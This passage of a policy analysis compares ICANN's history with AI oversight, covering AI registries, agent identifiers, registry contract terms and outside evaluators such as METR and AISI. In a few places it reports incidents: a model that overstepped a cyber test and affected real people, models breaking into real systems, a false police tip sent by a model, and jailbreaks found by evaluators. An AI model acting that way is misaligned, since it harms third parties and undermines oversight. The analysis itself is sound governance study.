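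Keeping everything secret has drawbacks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One, by Toby Ord, documents how Soviet spies got through the security of the American atomic bomb project. Another, by Zaidi and Dafoe, argues that secrecy can badly damage an organization's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs. An AI overseer could therefore keep its findings from the public and still lose them to a rival state. The public would also have trouble judging its decisions. ICANN came closest to capture in contracts it negotiated with one registry at a time, and it had published those contracts for comment.

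AI changes faster than the DNS, and this may be the hardest difference to design around. ICANN took about eleven years to set up its standing panel of arbitrators and fourteen to open another round of applications for new domains. Mueller's research group, the Internet Governance Project, says in *New Book Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025) that ICANN's organizational and accountability problems lasted for its first 15 years. Domain names kept working throughout because the DNS changed slowly. An AI oversight body that took 15 years to settle its procedures would by then be supervising systems that its designers had not foreseen.

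Vermeer describes a general form of this problem, the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet see what harm it will do. By the time they see the harm, the technology is hard to change. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the UN's AI panel called attention to policymakers' need for evidence in such a fast-moving field.

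| Feature | Domain names | AI | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common system | One root that everyone needs | Many independent developers | An AI body starts with no leverage and no fees |
| Incentives | Users gain by staying with the root | A developer may gain by breaking a rule | Voluntary rules are weaker |
| Main task | Mostly checkable requests | Contested judgments of danger | ICANN's disputed decisions are the better guide |
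| Information | Public file | Secret weights and test findings | Outsiders can check less |
| Pace | Slow | Fast | Delay costs more |

ICANN had the easier job in every row of the table. Vermeer concludes that internet-style governance suits AI only if AI poses minimal risks. For AI that could do broad harm and depends on scarce equipment, he would look to nuclear governance. That seems right for the most capable models. But as he also says, AI covers many uses, and a system for naming AI agents or recording who is responsible for them may have more in common with the DNS than with nuclear technology.

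### What could take the place of the root?

If AI has no equivalent of the DNS root, an oversight institution would need some other point of control that developers can't avoid. The root serves this purpose very well because everyone continually depends on it and changes to it take effect without the target's cooperation. The candidates for AI have only some of these properties.

| Gate | What its holder could enforce | What it would miss |
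|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Limits on who can train the largest models | Chips already sold, and models already trained |
| Cloud access | Identity checks, reports of large training runs, and cutting off a customer | Developers with their own data centers |
| App stores | Rules for apps on phones | Websites, business customers and use inside the developer |
| Government purchasing | Tests and documents as a condition of sale | Developers that can do without government customers |
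| License to deploy | Proof of safety before release, and withdrawal afterward | Use before release, other countries and freely copied models |

Chips have attracted the most interest because they are physical objects and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Software is much harder to restrict, as Vermeer shows from the history of American export controls on encryption. The controls slowed the spread of encryption, but determined users got it anyway, and American companies lost sales to foreign rivals. The weakened versions that companies built for export left security holes that people were still finding in 2023. Vermeer warns against any plan that depends mainly on controlling software or model weights.

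But chips are a one-time purchase, so the seller has little say over what the buyer does with them. Hatz also finds the popular comparison with uranium weak because chips are not radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect, and because nothing in the nuclear world resembles releasing a trained model that anyone can copy. Mueller made a similar point to Hendrix about the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models spread because anyone could copy them.

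Developers may also learn to train models on computers spread across many sites or owners. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists companies that had raised money for this, including Gensyn AI with $43 million and Prime Intellect with $20 million. These sums are small for the industry, so the threat to chip controls is still modest.

Cloud access resembles the root more closely, because a customer needs it every day and the provider can end it at once. But several of the largest cloud companies also develop AI models or invest in companies that do, so they would be enforcing rules against their own competitors. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, already worries that control of computing power shuts out rivals. He calls it a possible "ultimate bottleneck" (Wheeler, 2026), although nobody has yet given its owners a public duty. NSI's monopoly grew out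 of such a duty, which is a reason to take his concern seriously.

App stores and government purchasing are easier to use but cover less. Pisanty pointed out that governments already refuse to buy systems that discriminate or cause harm, and could apply those rules to AI without a new institution. A large government customer can ask a lot of its suppliers this way, but its threat to go elsewhere is credible only if another supplier could do the work.

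The DNS could itself be used to control access to AI, since people usually reach an AI service through a domain name or an app. But ICANN could not use it this way without exceeding the limits on its mission. Even if a domain name were removed, the website would go down but the model would keep running.

A license to deploy is the only one of the five gates that inherently imposes a legal duty. Hatz describes proposals modeled on nuclear safety rules that would require developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set level. A government can refuse or withdraw such a license without owning any part of the industry. But its authority ends at its border, and a license that applies only at release would not cover a model the developer uses internally.

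Governments could combine several points of control to cover more of the gaps, but they would then have to coordinate the chipmakers, cloud companies and licensing agencies in several countries that hold them. ICANN never had to solve that problem, because the domain name system had only one root.

### Learning from one case

Even if the two technologies matched perfectly, the evidence would be limited, because there has been only one global naming system and one transfer of authority over it. Nobody can test how the 1990s would have gone with the International Telecommunication Union in charge, or with the committee whose seven new domain endings NSF blocked in 1997. Hatz finds the same problem in the nuclear studies, where the researchers acknowledge that they have a single case, no way to see what would otherwise have happened, and a historical record that may be biased.

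Survivorship bias may make ICANN look better than it was. People study it because the internet kept working, but the root servers also ran well when hardly anyone oversaw them, so the engineering may explain most of this success. ICANN's survival also doesn't show that its design was the best available. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* makes this point about nuclear treaties, which contain the measures that states would accept rather than the most foolproof ones.

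Many of the people who wrote this history also took part in it. Mueller told Hendrix that he had participated in the long struggle over ICANN and had wanted an elected board. Froomkin was an early critic, Sims helped write the bylaws, and Bekele was a claimant. Their first-hand accounts are valuable, but those who supported ICANN's independence are likely to think that it turned out well. By contrast, CircleID's *Thirty Years of Original Sin of Digital and AI Governance* blames the 1990s for an assumption that technology should run ahead of politics and law.

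Comparisons within the domain name case are more reliable than a judgment of the case as a whole. For example, Verisign's lower fee for .net is good evidence about competition because the company and the technology were much the same as for .com. We can similarly compare ICANN's general policies with its single-registry contracts, on which stakeholder groups had no vote. These comparisons are small, but they point to particular causes.

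### When a lesson transfers

A study of other institutions for Microsoft's *Global Governance* recommends asking which functions AI governance needs instead of which institution it most resembles. That is good advice for using ICANN's history too, since a registry, a testing body and a treaty organization would each share different features with it. The rule for each function is that a lesson transfers if whatever caused the result at ICANN would also be present in the AI institution. Applying it takes three questions:

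1. What caused the result, and does a comparison inside the ICANN record support that explanation?
2. Would the proposed AI institution contain the same cause?
3. Did the result depend on a common root, checkable tasks, public data or slow change?

Because of the third question, lessons from ICANN's failures are easier to transfer to AI than lessons from its successes. If ICANN succeeded because of one of its advantages, an AI institution needs a substitute for that advantage before it can expect the same success. But an AI institution will probably do no better than ICANN if it shares a weakness that made ICANN fail despite its advantages.

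ICANN's neutrality over .ru was easier to sustain because governments on both sides of the war in Ukraine needed the same root. An AI institution could not count on opposing governments sharing such a need. The lesson of ICANN's 2000 user elections, that low turnout makes seats easy to win, applies much better to AI. An AI body that held an open online election would probably face the same problem, with more at stake.

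The history of .com applies only partly to AI. We can learn little from it about competition among AI developers, because they have no equivalent of Verisign's single authoritative database. An official AI registry would have such a database, so the comparison is more useful there.

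## What does the history imply for AI registries?

An official list gives its keeper power only if others have to check it before they act. Resolvers had to check NSI's list of .com names, so a name that NSI deleted soon stopped working everywhere. A library can delete a book from its catalog, but anyone who owns a copy can still read it.

Most AI registries are closer to a catalog than to the .com registry. A model keeps running after someone deletes its entry, unless a regulator, cloud company, app store or customer acts on the deletion. The lessons of .com therefore apply to an AI registry only as far as others rely on the registry.

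### Registries of AI systems

The European Union's AI Act calls for a public database of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, schools and policing. The European Commission's current text of *Article 71*, which creates the database, puts the Commission in charge, has developers enter their own data and mentions no registration fee. Each entry covers twelve kinds of information, including the provider's identity, the system's purpose and whether it is still in use, according to *EU Database Registration*, a guide by the compliance company Standard Intelligence.

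The database does not exist yet. Henning (2026) reported in July, in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, that the Commission would not open it until the second half of 2027.

It is also unclear whether companies already have to register. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2, 2028. The omnibus did not postpone Article 49, which requires registration, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows the Act's general start date unchanged at August 2, 2026. Henning concludes that the duty to register may have begun on that date. But the omnibus did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a company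 could argue that it has nothing to register.

Once the database opens, it will miss many older systems. The Act exempts those already on the market when the requirements take effect, unless their design changes significantly. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* quotes a member of the European Parliament who warned that companies now have an incentive to launch their riskiest systems early.

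Legislators did keep a disputed duty to register systems that developers themselves judge not to be high-risk. A developer in one of the listed fields can make that judgment if, for instance, its system performs only a narrow task. The Commission wanted to remove the duty. Industry welcomed the idea, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, but the EU's data protection bodies said it would undermine accountability, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that legislators rejected the proposal and simplified the procedure instead. Entries for these systems no longer include a summary of the developer's grounds, so the public will see which exemption a developer claims but not its reasons. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

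An AI system works the same whether or not it is in a registry, so the law has to give companies a reason to register. Selling a high-risk system without registering it can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to the online compliance guide *EU Database*.

China already has a working registry. Companies must file any generative AI service that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. Local offices separately register apps that only call a model someone else has filed. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 services and 435 apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By October 31, 2026, they had reached 1,245 and 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's public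 notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Many companies must also file their algorithms under older rules, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe for foreign clients in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

The notice also requires companies to display the name and number of the filed model behind each live app, so users and app stores can see whether an app has a number. An app's legal position therefore depends partly on another company's registry entry. If a popular model lost its filing, the apps built on it would probably have to switch models or close. This gives China's registry more practical force than the EU's will have, although regulators still have to enforce it.

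### Registries of frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued that the public could not tell who might be responsible for the benefits and risks of these models, and that a simple registration process should come before anything more ambitious.

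Hadfield then worked out a registry design with McKernon, Glasser and colleagues in *AI Model Registries* (2024). Developers would register a model before releasing it and confirm or update the entry twice a year. An entry would give the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, the security around it, the results of the developer's own tests, and how the developer monitors it after release. National governments would run the registries with little outsourcing and keep sensitive contents confidential. Registration would not require a license or compliance with any safety standard.

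McKernon and colleagues would fine developers that failed to register, but they would rely mainly on customers, since any business using a frontier model would have to verify that the model was registered. Of the proposals, this one works most like the root, because an unregistered developer would lose its law-abiding customers without a regulator having to find the model first. The rule would not cover a model that a developer uses only internally, since the duty begins with public deployment.

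Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to notify the Commission, which must publish a list of these models. The rules for these models have applied since August 2025. But customers don't have to check the list before they use a model, so it serves only as a catalog.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models. A registry of companies would be easier to keep because it would have few entries and nobody would have to decide whether a retrained model counts as a new one. McKernon and colleagues reduce that problem by letting developers group models into families, but a customer who wants to know whether a specific model is safe to build on still needs an entry for that model.

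### Registries of AI agents

A registry of agents could need far more entries, since one company may run thousands of agents. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for AI systems and recommends trying them on a small scale, mainly where a system makes payments or contacts people. Under this proposal, a payment company could, for example, limit how fast an agent without an identifier can make transactions, but it could not refuse such agents altogether.

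Their later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), leaves open whether identifiers need a registry at all, how to get people to use them, and when an identifier should reveal the user behind an agent. It also leaves open how to avoid the known weaknesses of certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' identities.

A prototype of one narrow registry already exists. *AICID* (2026) describes a system that gives each AI contributor to scientific work a permanent number and a public page, which should list the agent's name and type, the model it runs on, its human operator, and its publications. A journal could ask for the number when it receives a manuscript and check it against the registry. If the leading journals rejected AI-written manuscripts that lacked a number, whoever ran the registry would have some of NSI's power over a very small field.

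Developers can also name agents through the DNS. A company that holds example.com can call an agent booking.example.com, publish the agent's address under that name, and use a certificate to prove that the name is its own. The registrar GoDaddy has built such a scheme, the Agent Name Service. These schemes don't need a new root or a new billing system. The contest for .agent suggests that large companies expect agents' names to be valuable, but control of .agent will matter little unless other people insist on names ending in .agent.

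The DNS is better at helping people find an agent than at stopping one, since an agent whose name is suspended can still contact others. Kenny Huang, who chairs the board of Taiwan's domain registry, writes in CircleID's *How the AI Computing Paradigm Is Deconstructing Internet Governance* that large AI companies are building their own networks and bypassing the DNS. If he is right, much of the traffic between those companies' agents would not use DNS names.

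| Registry | Who runs it | Who pays | Main contents of an entry | Effect of losing the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database (not yet open) | European Commission | Presumably the public budget | Provider, purpose, status | None directly, but a fine for selling unregistered |
| China's filings | National regulator and local offices | Presumably the state | Model name and number | Service and apps built on it lose their legal footing |
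| Frontier models (proposed) | National governments | Presumably governments | Size, training, security, test results | Customers may not use the model |
| Agent identifiers (mostly proposed) | Undecided | Undecided | Model, human operator | Slower service from companies that check |
| Agent names in the DNS | Domain registries and registrars | The holder of the name | Name and address | Others can't find the agent by name |

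If payment companies checked a registry for every agent's identifier before each transaction and refused any agent not listed, deleting an entry would stop that agent's payments within seconds. Many supporters of agent identifiers would want this power for emergencies, but it would also put the registry's operator in NSI's position, because every agent that spends money would need an entry and could get one only from that operator.

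### How a fair fee becomes a windfall

An example with invented numbers shows what that position could be worth. A company spends $5 million a year plus $2 per entry to run an agent registry, and it charges $50 a year per entry.

| Entries | Income | Cost | Profit or loss | Cost per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $5 million | $5.2 million | −$0.2 million | $52 |
| 1 million | $50 million | $7 million | $43 million | $7 |
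| 10 million | $500 million | $25 million | $475 million | $2.50 |

At 100,000 entries the fee looks fair, even a little low, as NSI's $50 did in 1995, and an official could reasonably approve it. At 10 million entries the same fee is twenty times the cost, even though the operator has done nothing wrong and the contract has not changed.

Model registries are unlikely to grow like this. China's two lists contain 2,200 entries in total. With the invented costs and fee, that many entries would bring in $110,000 and leave a loss of about $4.9 million. A model registry will therefore need public money or a levy on large developers. A registry funded by a levy would, like ICANN, run the risk of depending for its income on the companies it deals with.

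### Terms for the contract

A government that hires a company to run an agent registry can protect itself in several ways, all of which are easiest to set up before the registry has many users.

It could tie the fee to cost, recalculating it each year from audited accounts. In the example, the fee would fall to about $2.50 plus a margin. But an operator that recovers every cost has no reason to save money, and someone has to review the accounts. By 1994, NSF's staff were too stretched for that kind of work. A simpler option would be to write a falling price into the original contract, say $50 for each of the first 100,000 entries and $3 for each one after that. At 10 million entries, the operator would collect $34.7 million and make $9.7 million, and no official would have to intervene.

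Rebidding the contract at the end of a fixed term, perhaps every five years, would reveal costs that an auditor might miss. The 2005 contest for .net cut the fee by almost a third. But changing operators could interrupt service. The .org domain changed registries safely in 2003, but the DNS has some tolerance for brief failures because it stores answers. Payment companies checking every transaction would have less tolerance. To reduce the risk, the old and new operators could run the service side by side for six months, which in the example would add about $2.5 million in fixed costs. That is about $25 per entry for a registry with 100,000 entries, but only 25 cents per entry for one with 10 million.

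Rebidding works only if the winner can get the data. The contract should make the entries and identifiers public property, so that the operator can't withhold them or charge for a copy. The identifiers should also be neutral numbers, like AICID's, so that an agent can keep its number when another company takes over the database. A name under the old operator's domain would tie the agent to that operator.

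Owning a registry's data is of little use without a current copy and someone who knows how to run the service from it. NSF had the right to such a copy but had nobody ready to run it. For an AI registry, an outside organization could receive the data every day and run the service from its copy once or twice a year as a drill. The drills would show whether a replacement was possible before the government needed one.

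If a government could get only two of these terms, it should choose public ownership and the standby copy. They make the threat to replace an operator believable, which gives officials leverage in later price negotiations. A price limit alone is weaker, as Verisign's .com contract shows.

A government could also run the registry itself, as the EU and China have chosen to do. This removes the private monopoly and suits the confidential registry that McKernon and colleagues want, since each change of contractor would expose confidential information to another company. But it does not guarantee competent work, and the EU's database will open at least ten months after the general start date of the law that requires it.

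### Secrets and licenses

Public entries can do harm, as WHOIS did by exposing people's contact details to spammers. An entry for a frontier model would describe its security, which could help a thief, and its design, which could help a competitor. Chan and colleagues point out that even a bare identifier has risks, because attackers might use one to single out a particular agent and its user.

But if the whole registry is secret, outsiders can't tell whether its keeper treats everyone alike. A reasonable compromise would publish who is responsible for a system and whether its entry is in good order, and restrict the technical details to officials. The EU instead puts entries for police, migration and border systems in a section that only the Commission and national authorities can read, according to the text of the Act on SpringLex, a legal reference site. There are good reasons to hide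 how a police system works, but it is harder to justify hiding that it exists, especially since the people it affects can seldom avoid it.

The other serious objection is that registration can turn into licensing. McKernon and colleagues rule out a license, but they also want customers to use only registered models. Under that rule, an official can keep a model off the market just by delaying its application. Domain names went through a similar change, from a plain list to one with conditions on trademarks and abuse.

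The law could limit this by listing exactly what an entry must contain and making any complete entry valid automatically after a few days. It could also require a written decision with reasons to remove an entry, and let the developer appeal that decision to a body outside the registry. That body would need the power to restore the entry, a kind of remedy that ICANN's arbitration panels cannot order.

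Some proposals go further than registration. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the US think tank Third Way, argues for mandatory vetting on the grounds that the present voluntary system leads to arbitrary decisions. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. Officials acted after another company told them about a way around the model's safeguards. According to Third Way, no systematic evaluation had found the model riskier than others. The case weakens the fear that a registry would give governments a new power to stop models, because the US government stopped one without a registry. It also supports keeping registration separate from licensing. A legislature that wants to license models can openly set the tests and the right of appeal, which would be missing if a registry gradually took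 on licensing.

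## What does the history imply for bodies that evaluate AI models?

A government that wants to license AI models needs someone to test them, and many of the people qualified to do so work for the companies that build them. By July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to examine the most capable models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That left open who would pay the outsiders and what would happen if a developer ignored them.

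### From a watchdog to a voluntary accord

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested around June that the government oversee AI somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration oversees flying, SiliconANGLE reported. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, used *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* to propose a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American brokerage firms. Those firms fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

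Hassabis's plan has four stages:

1. The body sets minimum scores on a group of benchmarks. A developer whose model reaches them becomes a "Frontier Lab".
2. Frontier Labs voluntarily submit new models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
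4. Once the procedure has proved reliable, a model must pass it before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

The body would at first consult the labs on its tests. Later it would write them on its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, and most of its money would probably come from industry. If the dangers grew, it could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

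The fourth stage is a license to deploy, and Hassabis does not explain who would decide that the procedure was ready for that stage. If the body itself decided, a private organization would be making its own approval compulsory.

On July 17 Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. According to Claims Journal's reprint, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the new regulator would report to the SEC. Developers had complained about improvised interventions such as the June directive against Anthropic's models. It was still unclear how the government would fund the regulator, what it would test, or what the SEC would do.

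In August, officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organization, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

The administration settled for a voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. Each company promised to adopt "robust internal controls" and to bring in an independent auditor to judge whether those controls worked. A committee of the company's board would evaluate the auditor's reports, according to CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story. The signers added that it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

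Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions unanswered. The accord is weak on accountability because the auditor reports to directors of the company it audits and nothing in the accord penalizes a company that ignores the findings.

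Trump also said about ten people would form a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise", but he does not seem to have named them. On October 4 he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner (October 2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent police a false tip about a homicide. The task force responded that companies had to report such incidents and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". In a later *Behind the Curtain* column, VandeHei and Allen (2026) call this a striking assertion of federal authority only weeks after Trump had endorsed a voluntary system.

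### Who controls the evaluator?

Government bodies and private organizations were already evaluating AI models before the accord. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the best-known private evaluator and has worked most closely with Anthropic.

| | Hassabis's proposed body | Auditors under the accord | METR at Anthropic | Government institutes |
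|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mostly industry | Presumably each company | METR's donors | Taxpayers |
| Who appoints | Undecided | Each company | METR | The government |
| Who grants access | Developers at first, then the law | The company | Anthropic | Developers, by agreement |
| Who can overrule | Presumably a federal agency | The company can disregard findings | Nobody, but Anthropic can redact evidence | Ministers or the president |
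| How to replace it | Undecided | The company hires another | Anthropic ends the access | The government reorganizes it |

The third row is the most worrying, because every current evaluator depends on a developer's consent. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy write that companies grant access at their own discretion, under nondisclosure agreements, one release at a time. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* likewise describes developers' work with CAISI and AISI as partnerships. A publicly funded institute does not depend on the companies' money, but it still needs their permission to gain access.

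Evaluators that need a developer's consent for access can still produce findings that are uncomfortable for the developer. Gadinis (2026) reports in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that AISI received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request), and published the result.

An evaluator can also cause harm itself. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with the usual cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published its own report on August 4 and no longer leaves internet access on by default. A government institute has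 to answer to ministers for such a mistake, but a private evaluator might answer only to the developer that invited it.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's work in 2026 is the best evidence so far of what an outside evaluator can learn and publish. In a pilot that began in February, it assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the redactions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of a review of Anthropic's February risk report. It published the second because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

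Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

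METR's next three publications came out within weeks of that announcement, but on different terms.

| Published | What METR saw | What Anthropic redacted | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 20 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Nothing, though it could have vetoed the review | Risk from misaligned models was probably low |
| November 5 (assessment) | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before |
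| November 5 (review) | The private risk report and other internal data | Some material, with every important omission described | Risk was low, but models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

The October conclusion was less reassuring than it looks in the table. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic mainly because its models had limited abilities, not because of its safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

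For the November assessment, a small METR team spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees. The team took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It compared recent growth in Anthropic's scores on an internal index of benchmarks with growth between March 2024 and October 2025. The new rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

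Readers have to take much of this on trust. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, which is much broader than the categories it had described in October. It said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible safety reason, but a company would also want to withhold such information for commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

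The redactions left some details visible. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private report had a central estimate just under two and allowed that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out.

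The timing of METR's review was less impressive. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on July 15, so the public waited about sixteen weeks to learn that those models might have crossed the warning threshold. Anthropic announced on November 10, in a filing for its share offering, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, so METR's review may not have prompted the announcement.

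Preparing for an outsider's visit was useful in itself. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems and found three. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, staff found a set the search had missed. That set contained a fourth case, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

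In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

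Gyges is right that METR lacks authority over the companies it evaluates. But METR publicly disputed Anthropic's account twice in three weeks, so it is hard to argue that friendship has silenced it. METR resembles ICANN's arbitration panels, which often ruled against ICANN but could not order a remedy. An honest finding is useful, but the company that receives it decides how to respond.

### Five design questions

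Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a body modeled on FINRA could work if its designers first answer five questions:

- How can the body be independent if industry pays for it?
- How will it handle findings that are themselves national security secrets, and protect itself from the spies who will want them?
- Why should allied governments, or a public worried about jobs and privacy, accept its judgments?
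- Who guarantees it access to models, and where will it find people able to test them?
- What should it measure, when benchmarks wear out and a model can change after it has passed?

The history of internet naming holds few lessons about secrecy or measurement, because the root zone was public and most requests to change it were easy to check. It holds more lessons about money and who sits on the board.

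ICANN gets nearly all its income from the companies it regulates. An AI evaluator funded by the companies it evaluates would be in a worse position, because it would also depend on them for data. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare the arrangement to that of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the issuers of securities paid for their own ratings. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators in the company, but it thinks pooled or government money would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

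An auditor's independence depends more on who chooses it than on who pays it. If a developer hires its own auditor and a finding delays a launch, the developer can hire someone else the next year. Both of them know this, and it can affect even an honest auditor's close calls. Trademark arbitration provides some evidence of the same incentive, since many law firms favored the providers where they had won most often.

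A public body could remove much of this pressure by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a levy on all large developers. An evaluator that collected a fee for each approved model would gain from approving more, much as ICANN gains from each domain name sold. Setting the levy as a fixed yearly charge on each developer would avoid that incentive.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would go further and separate three functions from the start, funding each from a different source. Only neutral, non-industry funders would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while companies could pay for shared testing equipment. Hassabis could object that only industry can afford the salaries and computing power. That is a serious objection for testing, but writing the standards should cost far less.

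Independent members would need more than seats on the board. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry governors, but critics still worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' own interests gradually shift. Another weakness, seen at ICANN, was that stakeholders voted on general policy but not on contracts with individual companies. An AI standards body would probably make both kinds of decision. Its experts might write a strict general test, and its staff might then privately agree to let an important model launch with a problem unfixed. The independent members should therefore vote on waivers and disputed results as well as on the test, and the body should publish its reasons as far as security allows.

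### Standards without a regulator

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, would keep the government out of the daily work. He argues that AI companies already have real internal controls. Microsoft, for example, has reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive uses since 2019, and in one it refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. But he says the companies lack an outsider to check that they follow their own procedures, and a written standard for that outsider to apply.

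Gadinis takes his model from accounting. Accounting organizations set up an international standards committee in 1973, and it operated as a club for about 25 years. Then the SEC refused to recognize its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the standard-setting board became independent of the accounting profession. Members had to leave their old firms and work for the board full-time, and a separate foundation paid their salaries. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

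He prefers this to a federal agency because of *Trump v. Slaughter*, a June 2026 Supreme Court decision that, by his account, left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. The president could then fire the head of an AI regulator over unwelcome results.

This is a good argument against giving one official the power to approve models, but the reform Gadinis describes depended on a public regulator. The accounting club reformed because the SEC could withhold something it needed. ICANN accepted limits on its board between 2014 and 2016 for the same reason, since NTIA could still refuse to end its oversight. A voluntary AI board that started without such a regulator would have little reason to cut its members' ties to industry.

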